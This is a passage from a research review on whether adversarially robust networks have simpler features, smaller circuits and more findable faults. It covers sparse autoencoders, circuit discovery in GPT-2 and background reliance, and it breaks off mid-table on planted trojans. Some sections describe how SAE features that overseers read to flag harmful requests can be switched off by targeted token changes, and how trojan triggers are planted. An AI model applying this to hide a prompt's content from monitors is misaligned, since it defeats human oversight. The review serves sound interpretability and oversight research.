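The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second discourages using many directions at once. In the pentagon, an SAE could write the activation for feature 1 as that feature's own direction with strength 1, or as the two neighboring directions with strength 1.62 each. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the first has a total strength of 1 and the second 3.24, so the penalty favors the direction that the network used. Other SAEs have no such penalty and keep only the $k$ largest values of $z$.

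Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on the activations of ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with $\ell_2$ perturbation budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active SAE features, reconstruction error was smaller for more robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition, since overlapping features are harder to separate, and could not think of another change that would lower the error. But activations that vary along fewer directions are also easier to reconstruct, even if the remaining features overlap as much as before.

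They also found that attacked images activated more SAE features than ordinary ones. In the last stage of the network, a repeated attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. We would expect an increase from an attack that adds up many small interferences, but an SAE may also need more features to describe any input unlike its training data.

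### Attacks that follow the overlaps

The toy networks discussed so far only copy their inputs. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies small classifiers instead. Each input has one block of numbers for each of $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest total. The network has to pass this information through $m$ dimensions, where $m < k$. The researchers can recompute the correct class after any change to an input, so they can separate attacks that fool the network from changes that alter the correct answer.

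For an attacker with a limited $\ell_2$ budget, the best change for turning class $s$ into class $t$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

where $W_e$ compresses the input into $m$ dimensions and $w_t$ is the direction along which the network reads evidence for class $t$. If a third class overlaps with $w_t - w_s$, the best attack also changes that class's inputs, even though they have nothing to do with $s$ or $t$. This may be why attacks on images look like random speckle.

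Gradient attacks matched this formula closely, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions gave 0. This match is almost guaranteed in a linear network, because the gradient that the attack follows is nearly the same expression. Attacks also failed when the overlap was gone, which is more informative. Networks with as many dimensions as classes stored the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempts succeeded at any budget tested. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs.

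The overlaps also help explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Networks trained from different random starts arranged features differently when the features were unrelated in the data, and 5% of attacks transferred between networks. The transfer rate rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into the same arrangement.

For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between classes predicted such side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded on the ten-dimensional networks, so something other than overlap between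 classes must explain most of that vulnerability. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. They leave open how adversarial training changes the overlaps.

### Robust networks that gain features

If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition in every network. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction across many networks and found that it often fails.

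They start from an SAE and calculate each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation across many inputs. The number of "effective features" $F$ comes from the entropy of these shares, and dividing by the number of neurons $N$ gives their measure of superposition $\psi$:

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j\sum_s |z_{j,s}|}, \qquad F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

Here $z_{i,s}$ is the strength of SAE feature $i$ on input $s$. If an SAE uses four features equally, $F$ is 4. If one feature accounts for 70% of the activation and the other three for 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6, because rare or weak features count for less. Bereska and colleagues say that a layer is in superposition when $\psi$ is above 1, meaning it has more effective features than neurons. On toy models with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition.

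They then adversarially trained small networks on images of digits and clothing, and ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10.

| Network and task | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes | Up to twice as many |
| Small networks, ten classes | Up to 60% fewer, especially in early layers |
| ResNet-18, early layers | Up to half as many |
| ResNet-18, middle layers | About the same |
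| ResNet-18, deep layers | Up to four times as many |

Adversarial training was more likely to reduce the number of features when the task was harder, and more likely to increase it when the network was larger. Networks with one layer of 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. The increase in the deep layers of a ResNet-18 disappeared when the network was cut to a quarter of its usual width. Bereska and colleagues call it "abundance" when a network has spare capacity and adds features that help it resist attacks, and "scarcity" when it has no spare capacity and loses features. Some results don't fit neatly into either category. With three classes, for example, mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them.

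This undercuts the simplest explanation of why robust networks seem more readable, which is that they hold fewer features. If so, a robust network that gained features should be harder to read than its standard counterpart. But the largest gains in features were in the deep layers of ResNet-18, and Engstrom and colleagues found robust networks' representations much more recognizable in the layer just before the output. They studied different networks, and Bereska and colleagues did not measure readability, so this doesn't directly contradict the explanation, but it does mean that a lower feature count can't be the general reason. Bereska and colleagues suggest that robust networks may replace uninterpretable shortcuts with richer features closer to human ones, or that only networks in the scarcity regime become more readable.

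However, the gains do not show that features overlap more, because Bereska and colleagues report them relative to the standard network's count. A layer with 512 neurons could go from 100 effective features to 400 and still have room to keep them all separate. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that robust networks represent fewer features than against the claim that their features interfere less.

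For the same reason, it may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's results on ResNet-18. Their networks had to learn ImageNet's 1,000 classes, compared with CIFAR-10's ten, and Bereska and colleagues' account predicts fewer features when the task is harder for a network of the same size. The two groups also measured different things, and an SAE can reconstruct a network's activations more accurately while spreading its own activity over more features.

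### Which features disappear

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, asked which features a network drops. The experiment again used toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but this time 30 of the features were strong, with values up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values up to 0.2. The weak features stood in for non-robust ones. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while standard networks stored all 100 features at the two highest levels.

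The match is perfect, but the setup makes a perfect match hard to avoid. At the highest sparsity level, about three strong features are present at a time, each with a value between 5.4 and 6, so a typical input has a length of about 10. The attacker may change the input by a tenth of that, or about 1, which is five times the largest value of a weak feature. Nothing a network stores about a weak feature can survive an attack of that size. The networks also only reconstruct their inputs, so weak features don't predict labels, unlike the non-robust features in real classifiers. Elimadi acknowledges that the stand-in is approximate. Elimadi also took the four sparsity levels from the range where adversarially trained networks consistently drop more features than standard ones, and left out the levels above and below it.

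The result fits the scarcity regime, since 100 features have to share 20 dimensions. It can't explain abundance, because these networks could only drop features, not add new ones. But a real network could drop non-robust features and still end up with more features overall. Suppose a standard network recognizes ferries from one faint texture. After adversarial training, it might ignore the texture and use the windows, hull, funnel and deck instead. The count would go from one to four, and an overseer would probably find the new features easier to understand. In that case, robust networks would be more readable because of the kind of features they use, not the number.

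Bereska and colleagues propose training a single SAE on a standard and a robust network together to see which features the two share and which only the robust network has. In ResNet-18, the early layers may drop fragile patterns while the deep layers add sturdier ones, but this is still a guess.

There is also some evidence from a language model. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found that SAEs reconstructed the activations of a robust version of GPT-2 Small 2.65% more accurately than those of a standard version, with 26% fewer features active on a sentence-completion task. GPT-2 Small has a lot to learn for its size, so we would expect a reduction under Bereska and colleagues' account.

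### From less overlap to robustness

Reducing the overlap between features might also make a network more robust without adversarial training. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary features with "monosemantic" ones, each of which responds to a single kind of thing. They obtained the monosemantic features either by applying an SAE to a trained network or by requiring features to be non-negative during training. Then they trained a simple classifier on each set of features.

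With correct training labels, the three classifiers were all between 66% and 67% accurate on a 100-class version of ImageNet. When the researchers replaced 90% of the training labels with wrong ones, accuracy fell to 34.4% with ordinary features, 45.9% with the SAE and 48.1% with non-negative features. Monosemantic features also held up better when the researchers added random noise to the test images.

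A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has one dimension for two features and can store either $x_1$ alone or the difference $x_1 - x_2$. Zhang and colleagues proved that the difference separates two classes better when the labels are correct, because it contains information about both features. But its separation declines faster as more labels are wrong, and once a quarter of them are wrong, $x_1$ alone does at least as well.

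However, these tests cover wrong labels and random noise, not attacks. In the earlier example with 99 overlapping features, an attack moved the reading about ten times as far as random changes of the same size, so a network could tolerate a lot of noise and still be easy to attack. Zhang and colleagues' methods also make features sparser, which may by itself stop a classifier from memorizing wrong labels.

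### Networks that use too little of the input

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) give an almost opposite explanation in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*. They argue that networks are fragile because they base their decisions on too few of the available features, so an attacker only has to change those few.

Their basic example has $d$ random points in $d$ dimensions, each in its own class. Any two points are at least about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest point tolerates any change shorter than half that distance. A linear network that outputs 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others is much less robust. Its output for one class has to be 0 at the other $d-1$ points, so it can respond to only one direction, the one at right angles to all of them. A typical point has length $\sqrt{d}$ but extends only about 1 unit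 in that direction. With $d = 10{,}000$, the nearest-point classifier withstands any change of length up to about 70, while a change of a few units can fool the network. In general, the network may be only $1/\sqrt{d}$ as robust as the best possible classifier. Gao and colleagues extend the analysis to nonlinear networks and report that it matches experiments, including some on ImageNet networks. However, photographs are much more structured than random points, so "root cause" is a strong claim to base on this kind of model.

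Gao and colleagues also dispute the idea that a robust network should discard non-robust features. They argue that a feature that looks fragile alone may be part of a robust feature, and that a robust classifier may need it. This seems to conflict with Elimadi's result, but the two setups differ. Elimadi's networks had to reconstruct every weak feature separately, so they could not gain by combining them, whereas in Gao and colleagues' examples many weak pieces of evidence add up to a strong one.

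"Using few features" can also mean different things. Imagine images of 100 pixels, where every pixel is 1 in one class and −1 in the other. A network that reads only the first pixel fails after a change of length 1. A network that adds up all the pixels fails only after a change of length 10, because the attacker has to move every pixel by 1. Both networks have a single internal feature, but the second uses the whole image. A robust network could therefore hold fewer features internally and still use more of its input, at least when the budget limits the total length of the change. (An attacker who may move every pixel by 1 defeats both networks equally.)

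Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues found in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that making a network more compressible, for example by concentrating its activity in fewer neurons, can create a small number of highly sensitive directions. Representing less therefore does not by itself protect a network from adversarial attacks.

### How much the counts depend on the SAE

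Most of this evidence depends on an SAE, except for the toy models and the class directions that Stevinson and colleagues read directly from the weights. Researchers choose the size of the SAE's dictionary, which limits how many features it can find. A larger dictionary may split "dog" into "dog facing left" and "dog facing right" even though the network has not changed. Bereska and colleagues compare this to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases when the ruler is shorter.

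They tested for this problem on a small artificial task. When the penalty on active features was 0.1 or more, the count leveled off as they enlarged the dictionary. With a penalty of 0.01, the count kept growing at every size they tried, and with a penalty of 10, the SAE suppressed the features altogether. They therefore use the count to compare networks under the same SAE settings, not as a literal number of features. Even then, a different random start can give a different count for the same network.

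Identical settings do not always make a comparison fair, either. If one network's activations are half as large as another's, its squared reconstruction error is a quarter as large, but its penalty on active features is half as large. The same value of $\lambda$ therefore suppresses features more strongly in the first network, which alone may lower its count. Gorton and Lewis reduced this risk by putting all activations on a common scale before training their SAEs.

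Elimadi's GPT-2 comparison also measures, without using an SAE, how quickly the variance of the activations falls from the strongest direction to the weakest. The fall became steeper as adversarial training became stronger, which supports the claim that the robust model's activations are simpler. But a steeper fall would also make activations easier for an SAE to reconstruct, even if the features overlapped just as much.

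## Whether simpler representations mean smaller circuits

A network with fewer or tidier features could still be hard to follow, because it might spread the same work over more connections. To understand how the network produces a behavior, an overseer needs the circuit for that behavior, which is the part of the network's computational graph that is enough to reproduce it to a stated accuracy. Elimadi's comparison of standard and robust versions of GPT-2 Small measures circuits as well as features, which makes it the most direct test so far of whether adversarial training makes circuits smaller.

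### Two versions of one language model

GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Elimadi first tried to train a standard version from scratch, but after 9.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) it chose the right name on the test task only 55.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. Every model in the comparison therefore started from the published GPT-2 Small and trained further on the same billion tokens of web text, in the same order. The standard model kept the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The robust models minimized a mixture:

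$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss under attack. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so the attack changes each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The attack takes ten steps of projected gradient descent and can move each embedding by up to a fixed fraction of the average embedding's length. Elimadi trained six robust candidates, one for each combination of fraction (5%, 7.5% or 10%) and $\alpha$ (0.2 or 0.5).

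The candidates had to stay accurate on the test task and resist more than a weak attack. All of them kept their accuracy above 99%. In an early trial, a model trained against a one-step attack had a loss of 1.20 under that attack but 24.70 under the ten-step version, so Elimadi required the losses under the two attacks to differ by no more than 0.10. Four of the six candidates met this requirement. In the most robust of these, the ten-step attack raised the loss by 0.362, compared with 1.642 in the standard model.

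The robust model whose activations an SAE reconstructed slightly more accurately also had 26% fewer SAE features active on the test task (1,196, compared with 1,612 in the standard model). The number of features that accounted for 90% of the attribution also fell, from 343 to 276, but their share of the active features rose slightly, from 21% to 23%. Attribution was therefore no more concentrated among the active features than in the standard model.

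### How to recover a circuit

The test task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A simple procedure gives the right answer by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other. Researchers measure the behavior by subtracting the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary".

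The computational graph has 156 nodes: 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 blocks that process each word separately. Each node takes the outputs of earlier nodes as input, which gives 32,491 edges. To test whether an edge matters, one can replace its signal with the signal from a corrupted sentence, such as one with the two names swapped, and measure how much the answer changes.

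Testing every edge this way is slow. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated all the effects at once from gradients, a method called edge attribution patching. The score for the edge from node $u$ to node $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and corrupted sentences, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. The estimates can be poor. On a task with Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that they explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, adapted integrated gradients to edges, averaging the gradient over several points between the two sentences. Elimadi used this version.

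The circuit of size $k$ consists of the $k$ edges with the largest scores, ignoring sign. To test it, Elimadi ran the model with corrupted signals on every other edge and calculated

$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k) - Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupt})}$$

where $Y$ is the difference between the two names' scores, averaged over the test sentences. Suppose $Y$ is 3 on the original sentences and −3 when the names are swapped. A circuit that produces a difference of 2.4 has a faithfulness of $(2.4+3)/6$, or 90%. At 85% faithfulness the difference would be only 2.1, so the circuit would already have lost 30% of the full model's lead for the correct name. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that were at least 85% faithful and used 1% to 2% of the edges.

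### Circuit size depends on the faithfulness required

Elimadi tested 16 circuit sizes, roughly doubling each time from a single edge to the whole graph, and recorded the first size that reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness required | Edges, standard model | Edges, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
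| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Simpler representations therefore did not reliably mean a smaller circuit. For a rough account of the behavior, the standard model needed fewer edges than the robust model or the same number. The robust model had a clear advantage only when the circuit had to account for nearly all of the behavior. At 95%, its circuit contained 6% of the graph, while the standard model's contained about half.

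The sizes are coarse, so the tie at 85% means only that both models first reached that level with more than 512 edges and at most 1,000. The advantage also looks smaller in the faithfulness values behind the counts.

| Edges kept | Standard model (%) | Robust model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 73 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 91 |
| 2,000 | 89 | 97 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 92 |
| 8,000 | 91 | 98 |
| 16,000 | 98 | 99 |

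With 1,000 edges, the two models' circuits differ in faithfulness by only four percentage points. The standard model's faithfulness then hardly rises until its circuit has 16,000 edges, so a small difference in faithfulness becomes a large difference in the size needed to reach 95%. The robust model's faithfulness also dips to 92% at 4,000 edges. If we require faithfulness to stay above 95% at all larger sizes, the robust model needs 8,000 edges instead of 2,000, and its advantage shrinks from eightfold to twofold. Still, its circuits were more faithful than the standard model's at every size from 1,000 edges up to the full graph.

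A better selection method might also find smaller faithful circuits than these in either model. The circuits for both did worse than the fully corrupted model when limited to 64 edges or fewer. Elimadi thinks this is because the ranking ignores sign and so includes edges that push toward the wrong name.

The advantage at high faithfulness appeared throughout the sweep. All six robust candidates, including the two that failed the robustness check, reached 95% faithfulness with 2,000 edges and 90% with 1,000 or 2,000. Elimadi also trained a standard and a robust model on FineWeb, a different collection of web text. The robust model needed 1,000 edges to reach 90% and 2,000 to reach 95%, while the standard model needed 4,000 and 8,000.

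All six candidates are compared with the same standard model, so they provide weaker replication than six independent comparisons would. Elimadi did not repeat the standard training with a different random seed, so we don't know how much the standard model's circuit size varies by chance. The two standard models needed 16,000 and 8,000 edges for 95%, a twofold difference without adversarial training. Chance would have to produce a much larger difference to explain the whole result.

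Results from a second task are inconclusive. Given "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 41. The robust model again needed fewer edges than the standard model to reach 95% faithfulness, 2,000 compared with 8,000. But it was also worse at the task. It gave valid years 0.442 more probability than invalid ones, compared with 0.671 for the standard model. A weaker skill may simply take fewer edges, so Elimadi does not count this as evidence. The result does show that adversarial training reduced the model's ability in a way that the task with names did not reveal.

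The main result therefore comes from one skill in one small model, with one kind of attack. Embedding attacks also differ from what a hostile user can do, since a user has to type actual words.

### What an incomplete circuit can hide

An overseer has reason to care most about high faithfulness, where the robust model did better. A circuit that reproduces 85% of a behavior probably contains the main mechanism, which explains what the model usually does. But overseers often look for rare behavior, which may depend on the edges the circuit leaves out.

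Wang and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. They found by hand a circuit of 26 attention heads that reproduced 87% of GPT-2 Small's lead for the correct name. When they disabled all the heads in the circuit that copy the name to the output, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case, their leads differed by 3.09, compared with a normal lead of 3.56. Using the circuit to predict the effect of disabling part of the model could therefore give badly wrong answers.

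Even a circuit that is 95% faithful could leave out backup heads, because faithfulness is measured on ordinary test sentences with the circuit intact, where those heads may contribute little. Elimadi looked for backups by disabling several components together, but the resulting circuits had only 10 to 14 nodes and remained far below 85% faithfulness, so we can't tell from them whether the robust model has fewer hidden backups.

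Even an incomplete circuit can help an overseer find a fault. Wang and colleagues' circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so they guessed that repeating the other name too would cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. But predicting a failure is closer to what an overseer needs than counting edges. Elimadi did not test whether the robust model's smaller circuits help people find more of its failures.

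### How much a circuit depends on the analyst

Edge counts are informative only if the method for finding the edges gives consistent results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran edge attribution patching on 100 random resamples of the same test sentences. Across three language models and three tasks, the edges shared by two circuits made up, on average, 56% of all the edges found in either. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this figure exceeds 80%. Elimadi recovered each circuit once, from a fixed set of 200 sentences, so we don't know how stable those circuits are. Some of the instability may be avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents CEAP, a method whose circuits were at least as consistent under resampling as those from the method Elimadi used, and about as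 faithful.

The analyst's choices matter even more. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied the same task in GPT-2 Small, on the same graph of 32,491 edges, and varied seven choices that a competent analyst could defend, such as how to corrupt an edge and how to measure the effect. Of the combinations tried, 7,561 produced a circuit. Half of all pairs of circuits overlapped by 4% or less. About 48% of the analyses attributed the behavior mainly to the model's early layers, and 44% mainly to its late layers.

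The 4% figure probably exaggerates the disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. A 10-edge circuit entirely inside a 10,000-edge one would have an overlap of only 0.1%, although the two analyses would not contradict each other. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, they pointed to different parts of the model in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for randomly chosen circuits. The method finds something real, but a second analyst might well locate it in a different part of the model.

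Elimadi compares the number of edges in each circuit, and two circuits can share few edges and still be the same size. But size also depends on the analyst's choices. In Mahale's data, the combination of how the analyst corrupted the edges and which corrupted sentences they used accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size, on a logarithmic scale. Elimadi used the same settings for both models, so the comparison is fair for those settings, but the fourfold and eightfold differences might not hold for others. The evidence supports a narrow version of the fourth premise, that adversarial training made a nearly complete circuit easier to isolate for one behavior and with one method of finding it.

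### SAE features under a change of wording

Most of the evidence that the robust model has simpler representations depends on an SAE, although the circuit counts do not. Overseers may also want to read SAE features directly, for example to notice that a request concerns a dangerous pathogen. This works only if the features stay the same when someone rewords the request without changing its meaning.

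Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove how many features would stay. For each test sentence, they replaced words with synonyms and recorded the model's activations for every variant. They then drew the smallest box around those activations and calculated the lowest and highest value, $\underline{z}_i$ and $\overline{z}_i$, that each SAE feature $i$ could take anywhere in the box. A feature is certain to remain among the 20 strongest if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value:

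$$\big|\{j \ne i : \overline{z}_j \ge \underline{z}_i\}\big| < 20$$

In layer 6 of GPT-2, only two or three of the top 20 features passed, even after Ladner and Althoff retrained the SAE to reconstruct activations accurately throughout the box. Retraining cut by about 90% the largest error they could not rule out, so they attribute the remaining instability to the model rather than the SAE. They point out that GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word with a synonym.

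The result is a worst-case guarantee, so an actual paraphrase would not necessarily remove the other 17 or 18 features. The box also contains combinations of activations that may never arise from any sentence. In one example, Ladner and Althoff started from a request about culturing a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight strongest SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, a larger language model, concerned biology. A search of the box found a set of activations, rather than a reworded request someone could type, for which all four dropped out of the top eight. The top-20 count is also hard to interpret for the retrained SAE that matched the model best. It had only about 14 active features on an average sentence, so some of its "top 20" were not active.

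In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed one token at a time in prompts to three language models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. A well-chosen change left about 20% to 30% of the originally active features on. When they targeted particular strong features, they could switch off about 90% of them. They attributed this fragility to the SAE rather than to the language model.

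To see whether the model's own activations had changed as much, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect one broad concept in the activations, such as whether a prompt was harmful. After the attacks, the probes missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. The attacks had greatly changed the SAE's description of the prompt but left information about harmfulness that the simpler probes could still read.

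Ordinary rewording did less damage. Replacing a word with a synonym changed about 30% of the active features but switched off none of the strongest ones that Li and colleagues tracked. An overseer who reads only the strongest features may therefore be fairly safe from accidental changes of wording, though not from someone trying to hide what a prompt is about.

The probes do not show whether the SAE or the model caused the turnover. A probe measures one direction in the activations, and an attack could move the activations a long way in other directions without changing the probe's output. GPT-2's 21% rate of changed predictions also does not show that the model caused most of the turnover, since the predicted next word is only a rough guide to what happens inside the model.

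If the instability comes from the model's activations, a robust model should give steadier SAE readings. If it comes from the SAE, an ordinary SAE could be just as easy to mislead on a robust model, and developers would do better to train the SAE against attacks. Elimadi's models would suit a direct test of this, because the standard and robust versions share a starting point, training text and SAE design. Elimadi compared the SAEs on ordinary text but did not check whether the same features stayed active after a paraphrase. Even the most robust model might not keep the same features active, because swapping in a synonym may move an embedding much farther than the 10% that model was trained against.

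## Whether robust networks make faults easier to find

A smaller circuit or a steadier SAE feature helps an overseer only if it leads them to a fault they would otherwise have missed. The fifth premise is that robust networks make this more likely. Ordinary test sets often miss the faults that matter here. For example, a network may recognize animals by their surroundings, or somebody may have altered it so that a particular sticker changes its answer.

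### Two sides of one problem

Some researchers expect the premise to hold because they see robustness and interpretability as two sides of one problem. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, surveyed methods for interpreting the inside of networks and listed four links between the two fields:

- Making networks more interpretable, for example by penalizing their input gradients, makes them more robust.
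- Making networks more robust makes them more interpretable.
- Interpretability tools can help people design attacks, which is good evidence that the tools work.
- Attacks can serve as interpretability tools, because a successful attack reveals something that the network responds to.

Ilyas and colleagues found patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. The usual reasoning is that attackers can exploit these patterns and reviewers can't read them, so training that removes them should solve both problems and make whatever the network still uses easier to inspect.

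The relabeling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues strongly support the starting point, but it is less clear that networks are vulnerable because of unreadable patterns. In the synthetic networks of Stevinson and colleagues, each feature was evidence for one known class, so all the features were easy to interpret, but attacks still succeeded because the features overlapped. Stevinson and colleagues argue that such overlap is normal in deployed models. For example, the language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from only 4,096 dimensions. A network could therefore be easy to attack even if people understood all its features.

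Making a network robust doesn't always make it readable. People recognized far fewer images generated from Nanda and colleagues' robust VGG16 than from a ResNet-18 that resisted attacks about equally well. Etmann and colleagues found that the link between robustness and aligned gradients weakens as networks become less linear. The two properties may both be side effects of limiting how sharply a network responds to its input, in which case a developer could get one without the other.

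The claim that readable features make faults easier to find is the weakest step in the argument. Training that removes patterns people can't see still leaves the visible ones, and some of those are bad reasons for a decision. Räuker and colleagues themselves want researchers to judge interpretability tools by whether they help engineers diagnose and fix networks, for example by finding planted flaws.

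### Reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training can make a network rely more on spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but don't determine it. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) distinguishes these from core features, which determine the label.

Suppose a linear model predicts a number from one feature of the object and one feature of the background, and the two features are always equal in the training data. Weights of $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ give identical predictions on that data. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$ can move the output by $\epsilon$ times the length of the weight vector. That is $\epsilon$ for the object-only model but about $0.71\epsilon$ for the model that uses both features, so adversarial training favors using both. If the background feature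 is later the negative of the object feature, the object-only model is still right, but the other model outputs zero.

An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change both features by $\epsilon$ at once, so relying on the background offers no protection when the two features are equally large. But if the background feature is always three times as large as the object feature, weights of $(0, 1/3)$ also give the right predictions. The attacker can then move the output by only $\epsilon/3$, so adversarial training favors ignoring the object.

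Moayeri and colleagues proved a more general version for linear regression on normally distributed data. The loss under attack equals

$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

where $\theta$ is the list of weights, $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the ordinary mean squared error, $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$. The norm $\|\theta\|_q$ measures how far an attacker can move the output per unit of budget. It is the $\ell_2$ norm for $\ell_2$ attacks and the $\ell_1$ norm for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The best ordinary model in this setting ignores the spurious features. Under attack, it can pay to accept some ordinary error in exchange for a smaller norm, and spreading weight onto spurious features is one way to get it.

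They then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, with two sizes of network, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and five budgets for each attack. One test, ImageNet-9, pastes objects onto new backgrounds, either from the same class or from a random one. A network that does much worse with the random backgrounds was relying on backgrounds from the object's own class. Nine of the ten networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks lost more accuracy than their standard counterparts, compared with five of the ten trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. A standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, while one trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 lost 18.9%.

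A second test, Waterbirds, uses images of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer. When the background no longer matched, all ten $\ell_2$-trained networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$-trained ones lost more accuracy than the standard networks. On both tests, the losses grew almost steadily with the perturbation budget used in training.

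Robust networks are less accurate in general, so they might do worse on any unusual image. To check this, Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on unusual photographs by its accuracy on ordinary ones. The ratio was about the same for robust and standard networks when the photographs had noise or blur, which affect object and background alike. It was lower for the robust networks when the photographs showed household objects in people's homes, without their usual surroundings and angles. This supports their explanation, although the changes in angle may account for some of the drop.

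The evidence is strong for $\ell_2$ training and mixed for $\ell_\infty$ training. All the networks were ResNets, and the theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which they often don't in photographs.

An overseer also can't treat a high robustness score as a sign that a network relies on good features. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green so that the tint helped predict the class, then trained networks on them in the ordinary way. The better the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the tint still predicted the class in the test images.

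### When the map and the test disagree

A network that relies more on backgrounds is not necessarily harder to oversee. If the map of a ferry photograph correctly shows that the network relies on the water, a reviewer learns exactly what is wrong. But if the map marks the ship when the network relies on the water, it is worse than no map, because it gives the reviewer false reassurance.

The gradient maps of robust networks may be falsely reassuring. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta found that training a ResNet-50 against $\ell_2$ attacks put more of the positive gradient inside a box around the object. But Moayeri and colleagues found that the same kind of training made networks more dependent on the background. A reviewer who compared only the maps would therefore conclude that the robust network relied more on the object, the opposite of what they would conclude from replacing the backgrounds.

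Both results can be correct because they concern changes of different sizes. The gradient measures the response to tiny changes, and a new background is a large change. A robust network might hardly react when the water gets slightly darker but still change its answer when grass replaces the water. The two groups used different images, so this explanation needs a direct test, such as drawing the maps for Moayeri and colleagues' networks on the images with swapped backgrounds. Until then, an overseer who suspects a robust network relies on the background should replace the background, not just look at the map.

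### Planted faults

Researchers can test fault-finding more directly by planting the fault themselves. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 by briefly continuing its training on ImageNet with a few altered or relabeled images. They used four triggers of each of three types:

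| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch pasted into the image | A smiley emoji makes the answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Change of style across the whole image | The texture of elephant skin makes the answer "ice cream" | 82–100% |
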